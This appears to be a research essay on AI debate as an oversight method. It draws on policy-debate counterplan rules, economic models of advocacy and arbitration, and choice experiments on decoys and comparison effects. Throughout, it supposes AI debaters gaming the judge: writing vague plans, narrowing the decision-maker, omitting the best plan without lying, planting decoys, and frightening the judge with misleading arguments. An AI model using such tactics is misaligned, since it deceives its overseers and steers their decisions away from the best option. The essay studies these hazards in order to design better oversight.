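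Affirmative teams responded by writing vaguer plans. They removed details about funding and enforcement, and then added words such as "necessary". In the 2008–2009 season, a team proposed that the government procure "necessary components" for an international fusion reactor. If the negative showed that some component did harm, the affirmative could agree, call it unnecessary and say the plan had never included it. That team won the season's Tournament of Champions. Another team later proposed only that the government "should means-test Medicare", without giving an income cutoff. Negative teams said vague plans left them little to attack, while affirmative teams said trivial counterplans had forced them to be vague.

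Banning small edits seems wrong for an AI challenger, because removing one harmful step may be the most useful thing it can suggest. But small edits are difficult to score. Suppose a challenger proposes hiring the software company's salespeople a month later, which raises the plan's value from $7 million to $7.1 million. If the judge just picks the better plan, this edit earns the same reward as the $15 million bank deal, and it is easier to compare with the original. If the reward is proportional to the improvement, as in the marginal value mechanism, the edit earns 0.1 and the bank deal earns 8.

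That still wouldn't stop a proposer from writing vague plans to avoid edits. The overseer could require a budget, dates and named steps before the challenger replies, and bar the proposer from reinterpreting them later.

### Counterplans that someone else would carry out

Debaters also disagree about counterplans in which a different actor carries out the policy. In the states counterplan, all fifty states, instead of the federal government, adopt the affirmative's policy. Fiat lets the negative assume that the states would do so. Liu objects that the states almost never act together on a controversial problem, and that nobody can choose between federal action and action by all fifty states.

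Victory Briefs, which runs a debate institute, published a longer case against these counterplans, using the example of a child drowning in a pool while the lifeguard is distracted. The lifeguard would be more likely than you to save the child, and if you both jumped in, you would get in each other's way. You should still jump in, because you can't choose whether the lifeguard acts.

The article also describes replies from the other side. John Katsulas argued that a judge's job is to evaluate the policies the teams present, and that experts do disagree about who should act. Frank Mitchell thought it more realistic to consider several levels of government. Roger Solt saw nothing in a resolution to suggest the action matters more than the actor. The article answers that a debate judge doesn't enact anything, and that the resolution is about what one particular actor should do.

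The article seems right about what counts as a forgone alternative, but an overseer shouldn't ignore other people's likely actions. In 1975, Lichtman and Rohrer suggested a sensible compromise of counting another actor's policy but weighting its benefits by the chance that the actor will adopt it.

An AI's principal is the person or organization it works for, in this case the software company. The company can offer the banks a deal but can't make them sign it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they agree, and the company earns nothing if they refuse. The offer is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 million dollars on average, less than the 7 million from the sales plan. But if the company can ask the banks first and hire salespeople only after a refusal, it can expect 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 7 = 10.2 million, ignoring the cost of waiting. A challenger should therefore have to propose steps that the principal can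 take and estimate how other people will respond.

Which counterplans are relevant also depends on who the decision-maker is. Victory Briefs discusses a plan, from a 1999 article by Michael Korcok, for the US Army to give Laos 47 Blackhawk helicopters. If the Army is the decision-maker, the only relevant alternatives are other things the Army could do, but if it's the Department of Defense, there are many more. An affirmative team that can name a narrow decision-maker can therefore exclude most counterplans. An AI proposer could similarly exclude a rival plan for a deal with a bank by addressing its own growth plan to the head of sales, who has no authority to sign one. The overseer should decide whose options count before the proposer writes anything.

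### Whether the challenger can go back to the status quo

The negative can abandon a conditional counterplan at any time and defend the status quo instead, but it must defend an unconditional one for the whole debate. A dispositional counterplan falls in between. The negative can abandon it unless the affirmative attacks it only on its merits, without offering a permutation or arguing that this type of counterplan is unfair.

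Liu defends conditional counterplans with an analogy about choosing a restaurant. A friend who is a little hungry suggests McDonald's. You have heard that the local one is giving people food poisoning, so you suggest Chipotle, but your friend points out that its lettuce is contaminated with E. coli. Even if McDonald's is less bad than Chipotle, you should both stay home.

DebateDrills' *A Defense of Infinite Conditionality* (2021) makes the same argument formally. If u is the value of an option and

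u(status quo) > u(plan) > u(counterplan),

then a judge who can choose only between the plan and the counterplan will adopt a plan that is worse than doing nothing.

Piliero (2022), in *Conditionality*, lists some common objections to conditional counterplans: they can take up the affirmative's limited time, weaken the clash between the two sides and teach students not to stand by their proposals. Liu replies that admitting a mistake is a better skill than defending a bad idea to the end. DebateUS's *Intermediate Counterplan Theory* reports no consensus, with college debaters tending to favor the practice and high school debaters tending to oppose it. By Liu's estimate, national judges are comfortable with one conditional counterplan but want to vote against a team that offers four.

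DebateDrills also argues that there can't be a limit, because each additional counterplan adds less unfairness than the one before. This doesn't follow, since shrinking amounts can still add up to too much. If a total above 10 is unacceptable, three counterplans that add 6, 3 and 2 are too many, because they total 11. The number of options can also grow quickly. If the negative can drop any parts of a ten-part counterplan, it effectively has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 counterplans.

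In AI debate, the judge should always be free to reject both plans, but this doesn't require letting the challenger abandon its own. A challenger that thinks the original plan is worse than doing nothing can propose doing nothing from the start. Suppose the original plan is to eat at McDonald's, which is worth −5, while Chipotle is worth −8 and staying home is worth 0. A challenger that proposes staying home wins, while one that proposes Chipotle should get no reward, even if the judge then decides to stay home.

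This would keep the benefit of commitment seen in the handwritten-digit experiment, but a challenger with a bad plan would still have a reason to go on defending it. Market making resembles unlimited conditionality, because the adversary can introduce any number of plans and abandon each one.

### What debate judges reward

Policy debate is good evidence about the loopholes clever competitors will find, but much weaker evidence about whether these rules lead to better policies, because judges reward skill at arguing for an assigned side. DebateDrills notes that affirmatives don't need to show "on a truth level" that their plan is the best available. Liu detests the states counterplan but still coaches students to use it, because other judges accept it. He also advises teams to keep notes on what each judge likes.

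A team can lose over a definition even if it has the better policy. Liu says that when teams argue about whether a plan has to take effect immediately, a team that leaves its opponent's definition unanswered has usually lost that argument. An AI trained with judges who decide debates this way would learn to look for similar mistakes, and would have little reason to find a better plan when it could win on a definition its opponent left unanswered.

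Some of the rules also give students protection that an AI proposer doesn't need. Heidt worried that affirmative teams couldn't predict which counterplan they would face, which matters when teenagers have to prepare for a tournament. An overseer choosing a real plan has no reason to protect the proposer from surprises, and one of the main things a challenger could contribute is a valuable alternative that the proposer didn't expect.

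## Economic models of rival advocates: interested parties and final-offer arbitration

Economists model rival advocates by specifying what each side wants, what it knows and what it may say, and then calculating what it will do. Their model of interested parties predicts when rivals will reveal the best option, and their model of final-offer arbitration predicts which proposals they will make.

### A decision-maker who depends on interested parties

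*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. Every number on the chart may be accurate, but the customer still has to wonder what the salesman chose not to show.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker choosing among several options when the best one depends on facts the decision-maker can't observe. One or more interested parties know the facts and care which option the decision-maker picks. The parties can withhold facts, but they can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify anything they reveal. The full-information decision is the one the decision-maker would make after learning everything the parties know.

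Sometimes a single interested party is enough to inform the decision-maker. Suppose furnaces have an official efficiency rating from 1 to 5, and customers will pay more for a better one. A salesman with a 5 shows the certificate. A customer who sees no certificate can then rule out a 5, so a salesman with a 4 should show his too, or the customer will assume the furnace is an average of those rated 1 to 4. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2. Only a salesman with a 1 stays silent, so the customer can infer a 1 from silence. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences.

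The second condition does not hold in the cases where an overseer most needs help. The customer knew that certificates existed, but the software company's board did not know there was anything to say about banks, so it could conclude nothing from the AI's silence about them.

### Three uses for a vacant site

If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough either. It does work when the parties' interests are opposed enough. Suppose a naive town council has to choose a use for a vacant site, and the local shopkeepers and residents know all the facts. The council believes any fact it has verified, reads nothing into silence, and otherwise trusts its first impressions.

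| Use of the site | Council's first impression | True value to the council | Value to shopkeepers | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Playground | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Library | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

If nobody spoke, the council would build the parking lot, with a regret of 5. The residents like the playground best, so they reveal the facts that lower the council's estimate of the parking lot to 4, and the council switches to the playground. But the shopkeepers would get only 2 from a playground and 6 from a library, so they reveal the facts in the library's favor. The council now picks the library, which is the best option, although it was neither group's first choice. The residents know nothing true that would change the council's mind.

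Call the full-information decision d*, and suppose that for every other option d, at least one party prefers d* to d. Whenever the decision-maker is about to choose another option d, that party can gain by revealing everything, so d can't be the final outcome. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) put the condition in terms of facts, requiring that whatever the truth is, some party wants the decision-maker to know it. The argument doesn't require the council to be skeptical or to have already thought of a library.

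Milgrom and Roberts find that competition also helps a naive decision-maker who is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Suppose the council wanted only the highest total for shopkeepers and residents. The totals are 9 for the parking lot, 11 for the playground and 12 for the library. Whichever alternative is proposed, at least one party would get more from the option with the highest total, so that party has a reason to argue for it.

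### A best option that nobody gains from naming

In another version of the example, two building firms take the place of the shopkeepers and residents. One builds parking lots and the other builds playgrounds, while the county would build a library itself. Each firm gets 1 if the council chooses its project and 0 otherwise.

The playground firm reveals the drawbacks of the parking lot, and the council switches to the playground. The parking firm could then tell the council about the library, but it has no reason to, because it would get 0 either way. The council builds the playground, with a regret of 9 − 5 = 4. Although the firms are fierce rivals, neither gains if a library replaces the playground.

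A more skeptical council could choose the library if it had thought of that option. Both firms would want to prove that a library was a bad use of the site, so the council could treat their silence as evidence in its favor. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings only the combination of competition and such skepticism is enough.

Unlike the firms, AI debaters have no stake in any plan until they name one. A challenger is therefore free to name the library, and in the two-round debate proof it would. But once the debaters have committed to the parking lot and the playground, neither gains by mentioning the library, just as Bob had no reason to mention Hawaii. An overseer could restore the incentive by rewarding a third AI, with no plan in the contest, for proposing any plan better than the winner.

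### What each side can reveal about the other

Rivals can also hide information when each controls only the facts about its own product. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its own drug works for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

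| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does (25 rather than 20, or 40 rather than 34). So both stay silent, and half the patients buy nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize joint sales, both would reveal, so in this example competition leaves patients with less information than collusion would.

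The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Company 1 can then raise its share from 25% to 40% by revealing the facts about drug 2, and company 2 has the same incentive to expose drug 1, so revealing everything is now an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that if any one party can always produce as much information as all of them could together, competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the parties want. Without that condition, competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences.

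This is a good reason to let AI debaters attack each other's plans as well as praise their own. Alice's point about the passport, for example, was a fact about Bob's destination. This also counts against using AIs with private information about their own plans, since a challenger can't reveal what it can't find out.

The proof assumes that the parties speak at the same time, that information takes no effort or money to provide, and that nobody can hide a useful fact among useless ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties speak in turn, each may withhold something it wants known because revealing it would prompt further disclosures. The marginal value mechanism had the same problem when an easy rebuttal discouraged the first speaker.

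Extra advocates can even leave a judge worse off when revealing facts is costly, as *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows. The paper starts from two people who disagree, each of whom expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own view. An advocate who thinks like this expects the other advocates' evidence to help persuade the judge, so it may withhold its own and rely on theirs. In this model, extra advocates don't harm the judge if the cost falls on hiding or falsifying facts instead.

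Milgrom and Roberts's parties also know all the facts from the start, whereas a challenger usually has to search for a better plan. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole about advisers who must work to find information. The employer can't see their effort and can pay them only according to its final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then do better than a single unbiased adviser, because they either find more information or cost less. That would be a reason to use a challenger even if the proposer were honest.

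### When nobody can verify the claims

If the council can't verify anything, the shopkeepers will praise the parking lot and the residents will praise the playground, whatever the facts are. The council learns nothing and goes back to its first impression, which favored the parking lot.

This isn't inevitable with every pair of advisers. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 paper by Battaglini, which showed that if a decision has several dimensions, the decision-maker can usually get two advisers to reveal everything, even when their claims can't be verified. The decision-maker does this by asking each adviser about matters where their interests coincide. If two AIs are rewarded only for beating each other, there are no such matters to ask about.

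Unverifiable advice can go wrong even when the adviser and the decision-maker want almost the same thing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects, and the decision-maker can accept it or take an outside option instead. The adviser agrees with the decision-maker about the projects but places no value on the outside option. Che and colleagues show that when the outside option is moderately valuable, the adviser favors projects that look better, even when another project would be better for both of them.

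Suppose the software company's board will certainly accept the sales plan, worth $7 million, but has only a one-in-three chance of accepting the bank deal, worth $15 million. The AI is credited with a plan's value only if the board accepts it. Its expected credit is $5 million for the bank deal (15 ÷ 3) and $7 million for the sales plan, so it recommends the sales plan, even with no rival and no intent to harm the company.

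So a lot depends on how much of a plan the judge can verify. Anybody can check a sum or run a program, but much of a growth plan's value rests on forecasts, and no document can prove that customers will buy accounting software from their bank.

### Final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator in an ordinary wage dispute hears both sides and can impose any figure. This encourages the union to ask for too much and the employer to offer too little. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must adopt one side's final offer unchanged, so an unreasonable offer is likely to lose. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) traces the procedure to recommendations Stevens made in 1966. Major League Baseball has used it for salaries since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical billing disputes since 2022.

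Final-offer arbitration is a contest between binding proposals, with no option to switch and no third plan. In 1980, Farber worked out the best offer for each side. In his model, the arbitrator has a private figure in mind, x, and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The two sides don't know x but agree on how likely each value is.

Let e be the employer's offer and u the union's, with e below u. The arbitrator picks the employer's offer if x is below the midpoint c = (e + u)/2. Write F(c) for the probability of that, f for the density of x (how concentrated the probability is around a given value), and m for its median. The expected wage rise is

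W = e·F(c) + u·(1 − F(c)).

The union wants W as high as possible. If it raises its demand slightly, it gains when it wins, but it also moves the midpoint by half as much and so wins less often. At its best offer these effects cancel:

1 − F(c) = (u − e)·f(c)/2.

The employer wants W as low as possible, and the same reasoning gives

F(c) = (u − e)·f(c)/2.

The right-hand sides are equal, so F(c) = 1 − F(c) = 1/2. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median m, and putting 1/2 back into either equation gives the gap:

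u − e = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, f(m) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap between the offers is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. Suppose the arbitrator's figure has a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The employer offers 3.75%, the union demands 6.25%, and each wins half the time, for an average of 5%. If the union cut its demand to 5.25%, it would win 69% of the time but average only 4.8%. Raising the demand to 7.25% would also lower its average to 4.8%, because it would win only 31% of the time.

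Brams and Merrill (1983) showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* that the two sides' offers stay at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions of the arbitrator's preferred settlement. The gap widens as the arbitrator becomes less predictable. Supporters of final-offer arbitration had hoped it would bring the two sides together.

### Debaters who care only about winning

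The union and employer care about winning only because it affects the wage. An AI debater's reward usually depends only on winning, which changes the result completely.

Suppose one side names m and the other names a different figure. The midpoint then lies between m and that figure, so the side that named m wins more than half the time. Both sides therefore name m, and the gap between their offers disappears.

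Many rewards would fall between these two cases. If each side cares about the wage but also receives a bonus worth b for winning, the same derivation gives

u − e = 1/f(m) − b,

until the gap reaches zero. In the wage example, a bonus worth 1 percentage point would shrink the gap from 2.5 points to 1.5, and a bonus of 2.5 or more would close it. Brams and Merrill (1991), in *Final-offer arbitration with a bonus*, returned to the subject of bonuses.

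AI debaters who care only about winning should therefore propose whatever they expect the judge to prefer. If they know the judge's ranking exactly, this is the top-ranked plan, as in the two-round proof. If they are unsure, and plans differ only in something like size or price, it is the median of what the judge might prefer. (For plans that differ in several ways there may be no such middle, for much the same reason that majority votes can go in circles.)

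This convergence wastes whatever the judge knows that the debaters don't, because a judge who sees the same plan twice has no choice to make. In the wage example, the average squared distance between the award and the arbitrator's own figure is 1 if both offers are at 5%, but 0.57 if they are at 3.75% and 6.25%. It is lowest, at 0.36, when the offers are at about 4.2% and 5.8%. Those offers are closer together than the ones made by rivals who care about the outcome, but further apart than the ones made by rivals who care only about winning.

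### A judge who starts out wrong

Suppose a town has to decide how high to build a flood wall, and two AIs know that 4 meters is best. They expect the judge's preferred height to be normally distributed around 2 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The judge picks the proposal closer to that preferred height. An AI that proposes 4 meters against a rival's 2 meters wins only if the judge prefers a height above 3 meters, which happens about 2% of the time. Both AIs therefore propose 2 meters, and their agreement reflects only the judge's own view.

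Arguments before the verdict can change this, because the AIs then have to consider what the judge will prefer after hearing them. Suppose flood records and engineering calculations would move the judge's median to 3.2 meters without changing the spread.

| Contest after the argument | Chance that 4 meters wins |
|---|---|
| 4 meters against 2 meters | 66% |
| 4 meters against 3.2 meters | 21% |

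The AI that knows the right answer, 4 meters, can now beat the judge's old favorite, 2 meters. But 3.2 meters beats both, so both AIs end up proposing it. The wall is better than it would have been without the argument, but still 0.8 meters too low. If both AIs open with 3.2 meters, they may not present the evidence, because neither would gain from it. Being able to present it still matters, because the evidence would defeat an AI that went back to 2 meters.

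The AIs propose the full 4 meters only if argument can persuade the judge to prefer that height. Milgrom and Roberts's result implies that if the AIs can prove every relevant fact and the judge accepts the proof, the judge will prefer the decision they would make with full information, and competition for the judge's approval will lead to the right wall. Otherwise the proposals are limited by what the judge can be brought to understand, as they were with Bali in the vacation example. Misleading arguments also affect the judge's preference, so an AI that can frighten the judge about construction costs might cause both AIs to propose lower walls.

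The judge might also avoid this problem by learning from the proposals. If two experts independently recommend 4 meters, a judge who had 2 in mind ought to reconsider. But an AI could then move its proposal towards 2 to win, since a judge who sees two different figures may side with the one closer to their own.

### How real offers behave

Offers stay apart in practice. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang studied 586 final-offer cases between New Jersey local governments and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. The union always asked for more than the employer offered, by 1.7 percentage points on average and by 12 at most. A side that made a more moderate offer than its circumstances would predict was more likely to win, which is the trade-off in Farber's model. Unions won more often than employers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to caution,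 saying that union members had more to lose from a bad award, so their unions asked for less.

The evidence from baseball is more disputed. *Convergence or Divergence in Final-Offer Arbitration in Professional Baseball* reports that claims of divergence fail where the parties have many motives besides expected money. This roughly fits the derivation above, since a team that also wants the satisfaction of winning should make a more moderate offer.

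Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, tested the theory on business students who had to divide $100 of experimental money. A computer played the arbitrator and drew its preferred division at random. In some sessions it drew from anywhere between 0 and 100, and in others from two values, 25 and 75. In both versions, the equilibrium is for each student to demand the whole $100. The students asked for about $56 on average, and their demands varied widely.

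Some students played under an amended rule. The winner received the arbitrator's figure plus the amount by which the opponent had missed it, so the winner's own demand didn't affect the payout. Suppose you ask for 60, your opponent offers you 30, and the arbitrator's figure for you is 50. You win because you are closer, and you get 50 + 20 = 70 because your opponent missed by 20. Asking for more would only have made you less likely to win. In theory, everyone should ask for 50, the middle of the arbitrator's distribution. The averages were 51.5 and 50.6, with most demands close to that.

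This experiment is fairly close to a test of debaters who care only about winning, although here the loser is also penalised for a bad offer. The averages under the two rules weren't significantly different, so the better evidence for the theory is how tightly the demands clustered under the amended rule. The students' demands were also far less extreme under the ordinary rule than the theory predicted. AIs may not be as moderate, because training pushes them towards whatever wins and gives them many more rounds than the 15 these students played before bargaining began.

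The New Jersey cases also offer evidence on whether a judge should have to choose one of the two plans. In 1996 the state changed its default to conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any figure. Kong and colleagues estimated a model from the earlier cases and used it to simulate how the later ones would have gone under final-offer arbitration. In their model, the arbitrator learns from the offers because the two sides know local conditions better. The expected gap between the offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration, where an ambitious demand did not risk losing outright. Offers made under final-offer arbitration gave the arbitrator information more than twice as precise as those made under conventional arbitration.

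Even so, Kong and colleagues estimate that conventional arbitration produced awards closer to the wage that best served the public interest as state law defined it. The arbitrators had less information than under final-offer arbitration, but they could act on it by setting any wage. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody observes the ideal wage. A wage is also a single number that an arbitrator can easily adjust, whereas a judge who tried to write a compromise between two growth plans would need much more expertise and might combine the expensive half of one with the ineffective half of the other.

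## How people choose between two plans shown side by side

The arbitrator in Farber's model has a fair wage in mind before reading either offer. Most people choosing between two plans don't start with anything so definite, and their preference can depend on how the plans are presented. Psychologists have tested this mostly with students choosing between products, job candidates or gambles. Their experiments suggest that seeing a rival option can help a judge notice something important they would otherwise miss, but can also mislead them.

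### Two dictionaries, apart and together

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, while the rest saw only one.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the dictionary in good condition, although that difference could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.1). The reversal between the two groups was far too large to be due to chance.

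Hsee explains this by evaluability, which is how easily someone can judge a value without comparing it with another. Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with twice as many.

In a second experiment, 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average offers:

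| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Offer when students saw both | Offer when students saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experience | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea how many programs an experienced KY programmer would have written. The experienced candidate therefore gained $6,400 from the comparison, and the other candidate lost $1,500.

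A challenger can use this to reveal a weakness that the judge can't see in the first plan alone. Suppose the software company's sales plan would cost $900 per new customer. The board may not know whether that is expensive until a challenger proposes reaching customers through banks for $200 each. The challenger doesn't have to find an error in the sales plan, because the second figure gives the board a way to judge the first.

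People can even miss dominance when they see only one option. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with those 24 pieces, several more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away, and people who saw both sets valued it more highly.

*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025) describes a later 403-participant replication of the 1998 studies. The replication confirmed that people who see only one option often value the lesser one more highly, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. It found weaker support for the claim that people who see both prefer the better one. An overseer using a challenger depends on this second claim.

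### When comparison exaggerates a difference

People's preferences can reverse when they see two options together instead of one at a time, but a reversal doesn't show that they judge better when they see both. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When people saw two settlements together, 75% preferred the one that gave them $600 and the neighbor $800 over the one that gave each of them $500. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Seeing both settlements made the extra $100 more noticeable, but it didn't establish how much fairness should count.

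Comparison can also make a difference look more important than it will be in practice. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues) replicated two earlier experiments, with some people considering several outcomes together and others only one. People who saw the outcomes together overpredicted how much happier they would be to sell 160 copies of a book than 80, according to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, a page in an online atlas of replications. FORRT records the replication as mixed overall.

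A challenger could win with a plan that takes eleven months instead of twelve, even if the company would hardly notice the difference. To guard against this, the judge could ask what the difference is worth, in money or another outcome that matters, before deciding which plan is better.

### The measure that both options share

People also give extra weight to whatever they can compare directly. In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment* (Slovic and MacPhillamy, 1974), people judged which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had scores on one shared measure, such as English skills, and each had a score on a measure the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other. People gave the shared measure more weight than the unshared ones.

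Suppose one student scores 70 for English and 60 for quantitative aptitude, while the other scores 60 for English and 75 for need to achieve. If every score counts equally, the second student is ahead by 135 to 130. If English counts twice because both students have a score for it, the first student is ahead by 200 to 195. (These scores are invented.)

In five experiments, Slovic and MacPhillamy found that the effect was hard to remove. Warning people about it didn't help, and neither did telling them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy. The effect was also substantial whether or not the measures had the same average and spread, so putting all the scores on similar scales isn't enough to remove it.

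This gives a challenger a reason to look for a rival that beats the opening plan on a number both plans include. The software company's sales plan and its price rise might both come with a forecast of next year's revenue. The bank deal's main advantage might be access to the banks' customers, which has no counterpart in the sales plan. A challenger that has learned what wins could then propose the price rise, worth $9 million, and leave out the bank deal, worth $15 million, without saying anything false. Hawaii lost to Bali because its advantages took too long to explain. A plan can also lose because the other plan has nothing to compare its advantages with.

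### A third option that almost nobody chooses

In Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, 153 business students chose between products in six categories, including cars, beers and restaurants. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

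The target dominates the decoy because it is better and costs the same. The competitor costs more than the decoy, so it doesn't dominate it. Nobody has a good reason to buy the decoy, and only about 2% of choices went to decoys. But adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, 56% against 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

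One explanation is that a decoy with a rating of 40 makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Decoys of this type added 13 points to the target's share. But lowering the decoy's rating to 30 had no greater effect, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that people like easy decisions, and it takes much less thought to see that the target beats the decoy than to weigh either of them against the competitor.

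The hospital's three plans for replacing its records system have the same structure. The plan to use the hospital's own staff is the target, the weekend switch is the competitor, and the contractor's plan is the decoy. If the judge continues to see all three, the contractor's plan could make the judge more likely to choose the staff plan. With equal weights that would be a mistake, since the weekend switch scores higher.

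The commitment rule wouldn't prevent this in a debate, because a debater can defend one plan and mention a worse version of it as one it rejected. In market making, the adversary can add as many plans as it likes. A challenger could therefore make its favored plan look good without improving it or attacking the other one.

Researchers dispute whether decoys work outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognize at least one of the qualities that mattered. The options included cherry and grape drinks, with a watered-down version of one as the decoy, and hotel rooms shown in photographs. None of the studies showed a decoy effect, and in several the decoy seemed to hurt the option it resembled. For example, adding a bottled water with an unappealing name reduced the share of people choosing a similar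 water from 70% to 52%.

Frederick and colleagues then varied only how they presented the options. People chose between a safe gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize, sometimes with a decoy worse than the risky gamble.

| How people saw the chance of winning | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | Chose the risky gamble, with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Number, first experiment | 14% | 28% |
| Shaded wheel, first experiment | 24% | 26% |
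| Number, second experiment | 21% | 37% |
| Shaded wheel, second experiment | 34% | 35% |

The decoy nearly doubled the risky gamble's share when people saw numbers but had almost no effect when they saw a picture. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this attraction effect in all their conditions, though its size depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) tested 954 adults in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* and concluded that such effects are hard to reproduce partly because they depend on how comparable the formats of the options' attributes are.

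*Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* reports that the attraction effect remained significant with up to five options. It also reports that two decoys worked better than one, but that adding more decoys could undermine the effect.

The failed replications are only partly reassuring for an overseer, because AI systems often describe plans in text and tables, with a forecast for each criterion, which is closer to the beers than to the fruit drinks. The simplest protection is to remove every dominated plan before the judge chooses, as the British guidance on comparing options does, but that wouldn't remove a decoy that is clearly worse overall and slightly better on one criterion.

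### How often one plan dominates another

People are good at recognizing dominance when the options are simple. Few of Huber's students chose a decoy, and in the 19 studies by Frederick and colleagues, the decoy's share never exceeded 13%. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to be harder to spot with more options or criteria, but a challenger could help by going through the criteria one by one. The judge wouldn't have to decide how much safety is worth in money, or compare plans that seem too different to rank.

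The trouble is that there is often no dominating plan to find. Suppose a company has 100 possible plans, scored at random on cost and speed, with no ties and no connection between the two scores. The expected number of undominated plans follows from a short argument:

1. Put the plans in order of cost score, with the best first.
2. Only a plan earlier in the list can dominate the kth plan, because every later one is worse on cost.
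3. The kth plan is therefore undominated exactly when it has the best speed score among the first k.
4. Each of those k plans is equally likely to have the best speed score, so the probability is 1/k.

Adding these probabilities gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

For n plans, the total is about ln n + 0.58, which grows slowly. With 1,000 plans, it is still only 7.5.

Extra criteria make a much bigger difference. With three criteria, the kth plan must be undominated among the first k on the other two. The probability of this is U₂(k)/k, where U₂(k) is the expected number of undominated plans among k plans with two criteria. Summing over k from 1 to 100 gives an expected 14.3 undominated plans. The same step works for each further criterion, and for large n the expected number grows roughly as (ln n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)!, where d is the number of criteria.

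| Criteria | Undominated among 100 plans | Undominated among 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 28 | 76 |
| 5 | 44 | 157 |

With two criteria, a challenger could prove that about 95 of the 100 plans are dominated. With five, it could prove this for only 56, and the judge would still have to choose among the other 44 by weighing the criteria against each other.

Such proofs are even rarer when the proposer is capable, because it doesn't pick its plan at random. If it knows the criteria, it can always open with an undominated plan, even one that is far from the best. Real criteria also tend to conflict, since cheaper plans are often slower or less safe, so more plans are undominated than the table suggests. Proof of dominance is therefore most useful against careless proposals.

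### Competitors who choose whether to be compared

Debaters can also affect how easily the judge compares their plans. *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2012) studies firms that sell the same product and choose both a price and a format for presenting it. A phone company, for instance, might quote a price per minute or a monthly fee. Each customer starts with one of two firms at random and switches only if the other is cheaper and the two formats allow the customer to tell.

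Suppose two AI debaters each present a plan to a judge, either as a budget or as a timeline. If both use the same format, the judge picks the better plan. If they use different formats, the judge can't compare the plans and picks one at random. The AI with the better plan therefore benefits when the formats match, and the other AI benefits when they differ.

If they choose at the same time, each AI's best strategy is to pick a format at random. The formats match half the time, so the better plan wins with probability

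½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

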